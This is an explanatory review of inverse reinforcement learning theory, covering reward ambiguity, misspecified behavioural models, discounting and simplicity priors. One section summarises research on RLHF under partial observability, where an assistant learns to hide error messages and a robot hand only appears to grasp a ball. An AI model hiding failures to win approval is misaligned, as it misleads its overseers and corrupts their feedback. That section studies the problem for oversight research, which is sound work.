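A user who can't ask still has to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards in the set. Suppose the user knows that b lies between 0 and 1 and the machine starts in state A with the buttons swapped. Always pressing A returns b, and always pressing B returns 1 − b, so either policy could lose as much as 1. Pressing a button at random at each step returns 0.5 whatever b is, so it can lose at most 0.5. No policy guarantees a smaller maximum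 loss, but if b is 1, random pressing returns only half as much as always pressing A.

The rule also measures how much harm the ambiguity could do, whereas a test of equivalence gives only a yes or no. Two rewards may have different best actions, but if the best action under one is nearly optimal under the other, choosing it loses little reward whichever one is correct.

Sometimes the safest reward to optimise is one that does not fit the data. Suppose two candidate rewards fit the data. One gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. A machine that optimises either candidate could lose 1 if the other is true. A machine that optimises a reward under which the third action is best would lose 0.5 whichever candidate is true, although that reward does not match either of them.

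When the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the rule can at most halve the worst-case error compared with picking any reward that fits the observed behaviour. The improvement can be far larger when the task is to find a good policy. If the observer knows only that a demonstrated policy is optimal, the zero reward fits, and a machine that optimises it may do anything. A reward under which only the demonstrated policy is optimal has a worst-case loss of zero in the same environment.

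Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the rule with a simulated person, Alice, who cares about the objects in three lanes of a road. From six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, their algorithm estimated how much more Alice would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Rewards consistent with the feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.20, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. Choosing one of these rewards arbitrarily could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback did not determine which policy Alice would prefer.

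The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. Assuming a driver is perfectly optimal, rather than nearly so, leaves fewer rewards that fit and lowers the calculated worst-case loss. But if the driver makes mistakes, the stricter assumption may exclude the true reward, and the actual loss can exceed the calculated worst-case loss.

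## What happens when the model of the agent's decisions is wrong?

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. No simple model describes people exactly, and Skalse and Abate note that data from people differ measurably from data generated by the standard behavioural models. An observer who applies one of these models to people is therefore using a misspecified model, and even a small misspecification sometimes leads the observer to infer a very wrong reward.

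### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate first defined robustness to errors in the assumed behavioural model in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let g be the agent's actual behavioural model and f the one the observer assumes. The agent has reward R⋆ and follows the policy g(R⋆). The observer looks for a reward R that would produce the same policy under f, so that f(R) = g(R⋆).

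In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can also produce.
4. f and g are different.

The distance is usually STARC, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. The 2022 paper instead used yes-or-no standards, such as whether the two rewards have the same optimal policies or whether they rank all policies the same way.

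Condition 1 guarantees that any reward that seems to fit is close to the true one. Condition 2 rules out cases where f gives the same policy for two very different rewards, and the observer avoids a large error only because the agent happens never to follow that policy. Condition 3 ensures that some reward always fits. For example, an observer who assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in a given state cannot explain an agent whose choices there vary. Condition 4 excludes the case where the model is correct, since it is then not misspecified.

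Skalse and Abate proved that, for the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, the definition reduces to requiring that the agent behave exactly as the observer's model would predict for some reward within ε of the agent's true one.

### Errors about the agent's mistakes

The table gives the guarantees from the 2022 paper.

| What the observer gets wrong | Does the learned reward always have the right optimal policies? | Does it always rank all policies correctly? |
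|---|---|---|
| The temperature of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent | Yes | Yes |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the agent makes mistakes in another way and still takes the best actions most often | Yes | No |
| Assumes perfect optimality, but the agent follows another model | No | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The transition probabilities | No | No |

A wrong temperature only rescales the reward. In the two-state example, an observer who assumes a temperature of 2 when it is actually 1 infers a reward of 2 per step in B instead of 1. The rescaling would matter only if someone weighed the learned reward against something in fixed units, such as a cost in pounds.

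An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model can also identify the best option when the agent's mistakes don't depend on how much reward they lose, but may misjudge the other options. Suppose an agent chooses among options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, taking the best 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The observer correctly identifies the best option but wrongly concludes that the other two have equal rewards.

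Assuming soft optimality is riskier, even when the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose a diner chooses between a street with three restaurants, each worth 1.1, and a street with one restaurant worth 1. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational diner chooses the street with three restaurants 52.5% of the time. A soft-optimal diner would add log 3, or about 1.10, to the value of that street for offering three options. An observer who assumes soft optimality therefore infers that the three restaurants are worth about 0 each and wrongly recommends the street with one restaurant.

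### A wrong discount factor

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can take a prize of 1 now or wait two steps for a prize of 3. Waiting is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent takes the prize of 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later prize, x, satisfies 0.81x < 1, and so wrongly concludes that it is worth less than about 1.23. An observer who knew the discount factor would correctly conclude only that it is worth less than 4.

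Choice frequencies don't correct an error in the assumed discount factor. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal agent takes the immediate prize 56.2% of the time. An observer who knows that this prize is worth 1 can calculate an exact value for the later prize from that frequency, but the value will be wrong if the assumed discount factor is wrong.

| Assumed discount factor | Limit on the later prize, from an optimal agent | Estimate of the later prize, from a soft-optimal agent |
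|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | Less than 4 | 3 |
| 0.51 | Less than 3.84 | 2.88 |
| 0.6 | Less than 2.78 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | Less than 1.23 | 0.93 |

The estimate of 0.93 still predicts the agent's choices if the observer keeps using 0.9 and the prize stays two steps away. If the prize moves one step closer, waiting is worth 1.5 to the agent, so it now usually waits. But the observer calculates that waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.83 to the agent, and predicts that the agent usually won't wait.

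In this example a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the reward, but Skalse and Abate proved that this isn't guaranteed in general. If the agent's actions affect which states it reaches, and potential shaping doesn't change the model's predicted behaviour, then any error in the discount factor rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. All three standard models meet the condition on potential shaping.

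Potential shaping is only guaranteed to leave behaviour unchanged at the discount factor it was built for. With shaping built for a discount factor of 0.5 and a large enough potential, adding the shaping to any reward gives one new reward and subtracting it gives another. These two rewards lead to the same behaviour at 0.5 but rank policies in nearly opposite orders at 0.51, so no learned reward can be close to both. Studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates, so observers are likely to get the discount factor wrong by much more than 0.01.

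### Wrong transition probabilities

The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities for even one state and action. In the earlier taxi example, the driver's turn earns 10 or −8 with equal probability, so it is worth 1 on average. If the observer thinks that a passenger is there 60% of the time, rewards of 10 and −12.5 also appear to average 1. At the true 50%, they average −1.25, so a machine with the learned reward would avoid a street that the driver is right to enter.

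If the observer's estimate is 51%, the same reversal requires more extreme rewards, such as 100 and −102. Some pair of rewards is extreme enough for any error, however small, and Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out the same guarantees as before. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

### Models that are almost right

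*Quantifying the Sensitivity* proves that, for any continuous model, predicting policies that are always close to the agent's real ones does not guarantee that the model is good enough to infer the reward. A model is continuous if a small change in reward causes only a small change in policy, as is true of the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models.

In the two-state example, suppose two agents get 1 for each step in B, but one loses 0.49 each time it chooses B and the other loses 0.51. At temperature 1, the first chooses B 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, although their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. An observer needs about 40,000 choices to distinguish them by two standard errors. If the observer's model mispredicts the frequency by half a percentage point, the observer could confuse the two agents however much data is available.

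This result matters little in the original environment, where both agents are nearly indifferent and confusing them would lose at most 0.02 of true return. STARC gives the maximum distance because it measures differences relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is tiny here. The loss could be much larger in a new environment, where the reward for being in B and the penalty for choosing it might no longer almost cancel.

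### Agents that change their minds

All three standard models assume exponential discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Before joining, a hyperbolic agent values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

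The paper describes three ways of acting with such preferences. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A naïve agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins.

An observer who assumes optimality and exponential discounting would misread both the naïve and the sophisticated agents. When the naïve agent joins the gym and then goes home, this observer must conclude that joining costs nothing or is enjoyable, although the agent actually made a mistake. When the sophisticated agent stays away, an observer who knows the costs and assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the benefits of exercise are worth at most 19, although their true value is 30.

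Modelling the discounting correctly avoids these errors, but other ambiguity remains. Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of naïve and sophisticated agents with Boltzmann noise determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. For example, if the rewards were 14 for joining, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home from the gym, both agents would behave exactly as before. But with exponential discounting at 0.9, the best plan is to join and exercise under the original rewards and to go straight home under the new ones.

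This matters to anyone who wants to help such a person plan consistently, because only exponential discounting rules out changes of mind like the one at the gym. In nearly every environment where episodes end, every reward has an alternative that explains the behaviour equally well but gives different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the agent gives to the next step, here 0.5, and even then the problem arises in some environments. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

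### What the agent believes

Even if the observer knows the true transition probabilities, the agent may not. Suppose the two-state agent gets 2 per step in B but thinks that each button works only three times in four. It then expects pressing B to raise its chance of reaching B by 50 percentage points instead of 100. It chooses B with probability 0.622, the same as an agent that gets 1 per step in B and believes the buttons always work.

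Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour cannot determine the reward, beliefs and discount factor together without further restrictions. The two-state example has nine unknowns (four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and the discount factor), but the policy gives only two numbers. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists can estimate from data.

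If the observer knows the reward, they can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players get 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chance of winning. For other settings, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a similar approach of collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using it to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour. Without outside information of this kind, an observer who knows nothing about how the agent plans cannot separate its goals from its mistakes.

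*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's world model, including its rewards and its beliefs about how the environment works, as only partly identifiable. It aims to find which actions the agent might take in a new situation, without necessarily identifying the world model. For example, if both two-state agents learned that the buttons were completely reliable, the one that already trusted them would still choose B with probability 0.622, while the other would choose it with probability 0.731.

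Beliefs also change as an agent learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well, so the usual assumption that the agent is near-optimal fails. They consider learners whose average regret falls towards zero and learners whose behaviour approaches Boltzmann rationality. For each kind, they either prove guarantees for methods that infer the reward or show that no guarantee is possible.

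### What an evaluator cannot see

People who compare recordings of behaviour can also have false beliefs about what they are judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system learns a reward from such comparisons and trains a policy to maximise it. If people see everything that happens and choose with Boltzmann noise, their comparisons determine the return of every recording up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where people see only part of what happens.

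In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A failed installation is worth −5, and leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. An evaluator who sees an error message values the recording at −5. If there is no message, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, and so values the recording at −0.5. A system that assumes the evaluator saw everything learns that a hidden failure is worth −0.5. When an installation fails, the assistant therefore gains 4.5 in learned reward by hiding the message.

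Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is general when what happens completely determines what the evaluator sees. For any policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent return. If that policy's true return is lower than the best policy's, the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation", as when an assistant hides errors. They call reduced underestimation "overjustification" when the policy sacrifices true return to make a good impression, for example by adding unnecessary detail to the log.

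A system that knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes recover the true return. In the installation example, the evaluator's judgements of visible failures show that a failure is worth −5. The value of −0.5 for a recording without a message then implies that doing nothing is worth 0. This works only if hiding a failure doesn't make it worse. If it does, perhaps because the user doesn't know to fix the problem, the −0.5 depends on two unknowns, the value of doing nothing and the value of a hidden failure, and can't determine both. Lang and colleagues prove that such ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret, although in other cases the feedback determines the return up to a constant.

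A slightly wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs need not do much harm. If the system assumes chances of 85% and 15% instead of 90% and 10%, it values doing nothing at about 0.29 instead of 0, but still correctly values a failure at −5. Lang and colleagues give a more general robustness result. In small proof-of-concept experiments, they also found that modelling what the evaluator can't see can improve performance.

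People can't realistically form probabilities over every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features. It assumes that the evaluator cares about a weighted sum of features but judges a recording by the features they believe it has. In an earlier experiment by Amodei and colleagues, evaluators sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. A system that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

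The evaluator's feedback determines the return if their beliefs about different recordings vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If every recording seems equally gentle to the evaluator, the feedback can't show how much they care about gentleness. Lang and Forré prove that the system can use a more flexible model of these beliefs in place of an exact one if the flexible model can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback still determines the return under it. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

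### Can observers live with mild errors?

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of contrived rewards is enough to break a guarantee. The pairs that break one when the model is only very slightly wrong tend to contain huge bonuses and penalties that almost cancel, and few people would have such preferences. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, they accept that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward remains among the candidates. One option is to consider only simple rewards. If the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the model needs to be robust only for those.

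*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with enough data, a reward learned from a soft-optimal expert transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour if one reward close to the true one explains that behaviour in every environment. This result covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal or whose temperature differs from the assumed one. It does not generally cover a wrong discount factor or false beliefs, because the reward that seems to explain the behaviour can then change between environments. In the prize example, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a reward of 0.93 for the later prize when it is two steps away and 1.67 when it is one step away.

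The experimental evidence is limited. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology. They found that misspecified models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. A theoretical analysis by Hong and colleagues gives more optimistic results for mild errors in the model. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single reward fits best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by the numerical difference between rewards, which can be small even when the rewards have opposite best policies. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites the same analysis as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, including in continuous control tasks.

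The prize example supports both sides. The observer has only one unknown number to estimate, so it cannot infer a contrived reward, and assuming 0.51 instead of 0.5 lowers the estimate only from 3 to 2.88. But assuming 0.9 lowers it to 0.93, so a large error in the assumption can still distort the estimate badly even when the reward is simple.

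## Which reward does a preference for simplicity select?

By preferring simple rewards, an observer can exclude the contrived ones behind many of the failures described so far. But researchers measure simplicity in several ways, including the total size of the rewards, the number of nonzero rewards, the number of times the rewards change and the length of the reward function's description. These measures can select different rewards, even when the observer knows exactly how the agent makes its choices.

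### Penalising large rewards

Ng and Russell combined two preferences. To avoid the zero reward, they looked for rewards that make the demonstrated actions clearly better than the alternatives. Call the margin in a state the difference in value between where the demonstrated action leads and where the best alternative leads. Their method, as The Gradient and the slides from Brown University describe it, chooses the reward that maximises

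(sum of the margins) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states)

with a cap on the size of each reward, because otherwise doubling a reward could double its score. The second term is called a 1-norm penalty. It tends to make the reward exactly zero in most states, and a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

In the two-state example, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in both states. If the cap is 1 and λ is below 2, the method selects −1 per step in A and 1 per step in B. This differs from the true reward only by scale and a constant, so the optimal policy is the same. If λ is above 2, the method selects zero everywhere. The zero reward is always the simplest, so a preference for simplicity has to be limited to avoid selecting it.

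Ramachandran and Amir express the preference as a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that is set before the observer sees any behaviour. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggest a Beta prior, which favours values at the two ends of the range. The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is a 1-norm penalty. They prove that when the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

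They prefer the average of the probable rewards, because the single most probable one may be unrepresentative. In one of their examples, a high reward in any one of three states could explain the behaviour. Averaging those explanations gives a moderate reward in all three states, so the average is less sparse than any of them. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim found that the average can also fail to explain the behaviour. It includes many rewards that do not fit, and these can outweigh the ones that do.

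Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method, using a uniform prior, with Ng and Russell's method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward. This is weak evidence against preferring simple rewards, because the true rewards were drawn from a Gaussian distribution and were not sparse. The agents were also imperfect, which only the Bayesian method allowed for.

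### Maximum entropy is a different preference

Maximum-entropy IRL also selects one explanation from many, but its preference concerns behaviour, not the simplicity of the reward. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as choosing the "most non-committal" reward. Among all trajectory distributions with the same average features as the demonstrations, the method picks the one closest to what the environment's dynamics alone would produce. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, similarly write that the predictions commit to no particular behaviour beyond what the observed features require.

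According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the soft-optimal agent's entropy bonus is meant to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. It does not penalise complicated rewards.

In the two-state example, the result depends on the features the observer supplies. The method gives "being in B" a weight of 1 if that is the only feature, and "choosing B" a weight of 0.5 if that is the only feature. With both features, all weights that satisfy c + 0.5b = 0.5 fit equally well, where b is the weight on "being in B" and c is the weight on "choosing B", and maximising entropy does not select among them. Snoswell and colleagues write that the method leads to a unique set of reward parameters, but this is true only if every combination of features is detectable in the agent's behaviour.

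### The sparsest rewards in the two-state example

Suppose the observer knows that the two-state agent is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and has watched it long enough to know its policy exactly. A reward on states and actions has four entries, one for each action in each state. Every fitting reward comes from the true one by potential shaping, so with potentials x for state A and y for state B, the entries are:

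| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| In state A | 0.5x | x − 0.5y |
| In state B | 1 + y − 0.5x | 1 + 0.5y |

Setting any two entries to zero gives two equations that determine x and y. There are six ways to choose two entries, and in each case the other two are non-zero. Six rewards therefore tie as the sparsest, with two non-zero entries each. The next table shows the total size of each reward, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and where a machine that optimises the reward ends up after the two actions swap their effects.

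| Sparsest fitting rewards | Total size | Where the machine settles after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in B (the true reward) | 2 | B |
| −1 per step in A | 2 | B |
| 1 for choosing B in state A, −1 for choosing A in state B | 2 | A |
| 0.5 for each choice of B | 1 | A |
| −0.5 for each choice of A | 1 | A |
| −1/3 for choosing A in state A, 1/3 for choosing B in state B | 2/3 | A |

Preferring the reward with the fewest non-zero entries does not identify the true reward, and preferring the one with the smallest total size selects a wrong one. The smallest reward is negative for staying in A and positive for staying in B. After the swap, choosing A in state A no longer keeps the agent there, but the reward still penalises that choice. An agent maximising this reward therefore chooses B, stays in A and gets the lowest possible true return.

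The penalty on size favours this reward because of the discount. The agent receives a reward for being in B one step after choosing B, so discounting halves it, and it must be 1 to raise the log-odds of that choice by 0.5. A reward for the choice itself need only be 0.5. The rewards of 1/3 can be smaller still because choosing B brings an immediate advantage of 1/3 and leads to a state worth 1/3 more, which adds 1/6 after discounting.

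A penalty on the sum of squares does no better. It selects rewards of −0.3 and 0.1 for choosing A and B in state A, and −0.1 and 0.3 for choosing them in state B. None of these rewards is zero, because squaring makes the penalty on small rewards very small. A machine with this reward function also settles in A after the swap.

More data from the same environment would not correct the choice of reward. All six rewards give the observed choices the same probability, so only the prior distinguishes them. With a Laplacian prior proportional to exp(−total size), the smallest reward has e^(4/3), or about 3.8, times the posterior probability density of the true one.

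The failure also depends on how the observer writes the reward. The smallest reward would still lead the machine to B after the swap if it were written as −1/3 for arriving in A from A and 1/3 for arriving in B from B, because it would then differ from the true reward only by shaping on the next state. If the reward must instead depend only on the state, the sparsest candidates are 1 per step in B and −1 per step in A. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the same pair to introduce the ambiguity: an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Here the two rewards differ only by a constant, so either would lead the machine to B after the swap. The state-only assumption therefore prevents the failure, and sparsity only chooses the constant.

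### A sparse reward on a grid

A preference for simplicity can help more when the environment is larger and the true reward is sparse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on their grid of 36 cells, where the expert had a reward of 0.5 in two cells and zero in the others. The learner considered rewards that depended only on the cell, under one of two limits. One required the absolute values of the 36 rewards to add up to at most 1, and the other required their squares to add up to at most 0.5. The true reward is exactly at both limits.

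A mistaken reward of 0.01 in one grid cell uses up 1% of the limit on absolute values but only 0.02% of the limit on squared values. The limit on squared values therefore does little to discourage small false rewards all over the grid.

The researchers gave the learner between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations and repeated each test ten times. With the limit on absolute values, the learned rewards were much closer to the true one, ignoring constants, even when the learner did not know the rules restricting where the expert could go. Its policy was quite wrong in that case, however. The researchers attribute the improvement to sparsity. The test favoured this limit because the true reward was sparse in exactly the features the learner used and the limit matched the reward's size. A real observer would have to guess both the features and the size.

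### Rewards that seldom change

An agent's goals may also change over time. Shehab and colleagues study a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 that acts for T steps and may have a different reward at each step. The rewards that fit have the familiar form, with a separate v for each step:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s′)], with v_T = 0

Since an approaching deadline can change the policy even when the reward is constant, the researchers look for the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes:

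minimise the number of steps at which r_{t+1} ≠ r_t, among all sequences that fit

Finding the sparsest solution to a set of linear equations is usually very hard, but here a greedy algorithm finds it in polynomial time. It starts at the deadline and works backwards:

1. Solve linear equations to test whether one constant reward could explain the behaviour from some step to the deadline.
2. Use binary search to find the earliest step for which this is possible, and place a change of reward there.
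3. Treat that step as the new deadline, using the values already computed for what comes later, and repeat until reaching the first step.

Each stretch goes as far back as it can, so no other solution can cover the whole period with fewer stretches. This argument requires that the reward chosen for a later stretch never shortens an earlier one. It cannot, because adding the same potential shaping at every step of the earlier stretch compensates for any change in the later values and keeps the reward constant. (The paper's own proof adjusts only the last step of the stretch, which would generally make the reward change there, but shaping every step repairs it.)

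Choice frequencies estimated from real data contain sampling noise, so a reward fitted to them exactly would change at almost every step. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept any sequence of rewards that fits the estimates to within a margin of error, which shrinks as the data grow. If the agent visits 25 squares equally often and takes each of five actions equally often, the margin on each log-probability at their confidence level is about 0.14 with 200,000 trajectories and 0.02 with 8 million.

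They tested the algorithm on a windy grid of 25 squares, with five actions and 50 time steps. The reward changed at five random times. Each change added a random amount to every entry, up to a maximum that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. The table gives averages over ten reward functions. The agreement score measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is the level expected by chance.

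| Trajectories | Changes found (true number 5) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.674 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.881 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |

The agent changed its goals five times, and the algorithm never found more changes than that. If the true sequence fits within the margin, the simplest sequence that fits cannot have more changes than the true one. With 200,000 trajectories, the algorithm found only about one change. Its reward was underspecified, because it merged periods in which the agent wanted different things. The researchers regard this as a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it keeps noise out of the reward. But someone who read the result as a history of the agent's goals would miss most of the changes, and even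 on a tiny grid the algorithm needed millions of trajectories to find them all.

### Few features

In their other problem, Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, without knowing the features or the weights. If the rewards for all the steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features required is the rank of that matrix:

minimise the rank of [r_0 … r_{T−1}], among all sequences that fit

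Minimising the matrix's rank exactly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of its singular values instead. This sum is a substitute for rank, much as the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries is a substitute for the number of non-zero entries.

In the experiment, an agent on the same grid was rewarded for being at home and for being at a water source, and the weights on the two drifted randomly. The method recovered both features. Dynamic IRL, a rival method, recovered noisier versions, but it had far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many. The researchers aligned their recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, since many pairs of features span the same set of rewards.

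They then tested the learned rewards on two new grids, one with walls and one with "sticky" squares where every action had an 80% chance of leaving the agent in place. They scored each resulting policy by how probable it made the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The table gives log-likelihoods, so higher numbers are better, although the paper's text calls them negative log-likelihoods.

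| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Optimal for the dynamic IRL reward | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Optimal for a constant maximum-entropy reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank reward came closest to the true one in both grids, though the gap between them was about ten times as large on the sticky grid as on the grid with walls. On the grid with walls, both rival rewards did worse than copying the old policy. The constant reward was too simple for this agent because it had the true features but could not represent the changing weights. The rival rewards depended only on the state, which usually helps transfer, while the low-rank reward could also depend on the action. These results show that a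 preference for few features can select a reward that transfers well when the agent has few features and the observer knows its policy exactly.

### A simple reward with a few prohibitions

Sometimes the simplest explanation is a simple reward plus a prohibition, rather than a more complicated reward. An observer need only add one prohibition to a reward for short journeys to explain why the commuter in an earlier example avoids a bridge closed to lorries. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known, simple reward and look for the prohibitions that make the demonstrations most likely.

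If an agent takes each permitted path with probability proportional to exp(total reward), then forbidding paths that nobody took raises the probability of the paths that people did take. If the forbidden paths had a total probability of p before the ban, the ban makes N demonstrations 1/(1 − p)^N times as likely. For example, banning a shortcut that half of all unrestricted walkers would use makes ten demonstrations 1,024 times as likely, while banning something that one walker in a thousand would do makes 100 demonstrations only about 1.1 times as likely.

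Without a preference for few prohibitions, the best explanation is extremely overspecified because it forbids everything the agent was not seen to do. Scobee and Sastry instead add one prohibition at a time, choosing the one that eliminates the most probability, and stop when the next would improve the match between predicted and observed paths by less than a threshold. They prove that, at every step, the chosen prohibitions eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

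On a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations, every prohibition the method found was real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and agents would hardly ever have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules closely matched the observed paths, but many of the rules were false.

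The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then inferred prohibitions from the paths around the obstacle. The method marked only some of the obstacle's squares as prohibited, and wrongly marked three squares outside it. A lower threshold might have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false prohibitions. The method can infer a rule only if every demonstration obeys it, so one person stepping on an obstacle could keep the method from detecting it.

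### Short descriptions

A reward can have a short description even if it has many non-zero entries. "Avoid lava" is one phrase, but a table of rewards would need a penalty for every square of lava. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) represents rewards as short, readable programs and searches for the program most likely to explain the demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines, which are small automata that track what has already happened. These formats can express rewards that depend on the agent's history, such as a reward for visiting one place before another.

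Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia infer tasks written in logic. In their experiment, an agent had to reach a recharging square within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it got wet. They scored how well combinations of these three clauses explained six demonstrations, one of which failed. Each score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood relative to an agent acting at random. The full task scored 27, the task without the lava clause scored 15, and the recharging clause alone scored 5.

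The researchers did not set a prior over tasks, though they consider a good one essential to avoid overfitting. We can use their scores to work out what a preference for short tasks would do. Suppose each additional clause makes a task f times less probable under the prior. The full task wins as long as f is below e⁹, or about 8,000. Above that, the empty task wins, under which the agent has no goal. No task with one or two clauses wins at any value of f. With half as many demonstrations, each as informative as before, the switch would happen at an f of about 90. A prior that selects the full task when data are plentiful can therefore select the empty task when data are scarce.

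### How strong should the preference be?

A preference for simplicity is most useful when the true reward has a short description in the observer's format and the wrong rewards do not. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 lives in a corridor of ten squares, can move left or right, and gets 1 for each step in the rightmost square. The true reward has two non-zero entries out of 20. The reward log π, which only restates the policy, has 20 non-zero entries, so a preference for sparse rewards easily rules it out. Another reward gives 0.5 for each move that takes the agent into the last square or keeps it there. It also has two non-zero entries, so sparsity cannot separate it from the true reward, and a penalty on total size would favour it.

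The right strength for a preference for simplicity also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the two-state agent makes 100 choices from each state, choosing B 60 times from A and 66 times from B. An exact fit gives the agent a reward of about 0.13 for staying where it is, but an agent that cares only about being in B would often produce a difference this large by chance. A preference for fewer features removes the reward for staying and so avoids an overspecified reward. If the agent really does like staying that much, however, the same preference produces an underspecified reward, and the observer needs roughly 500 choices from each state before the estimated reward for staying exceeds two standard errors.

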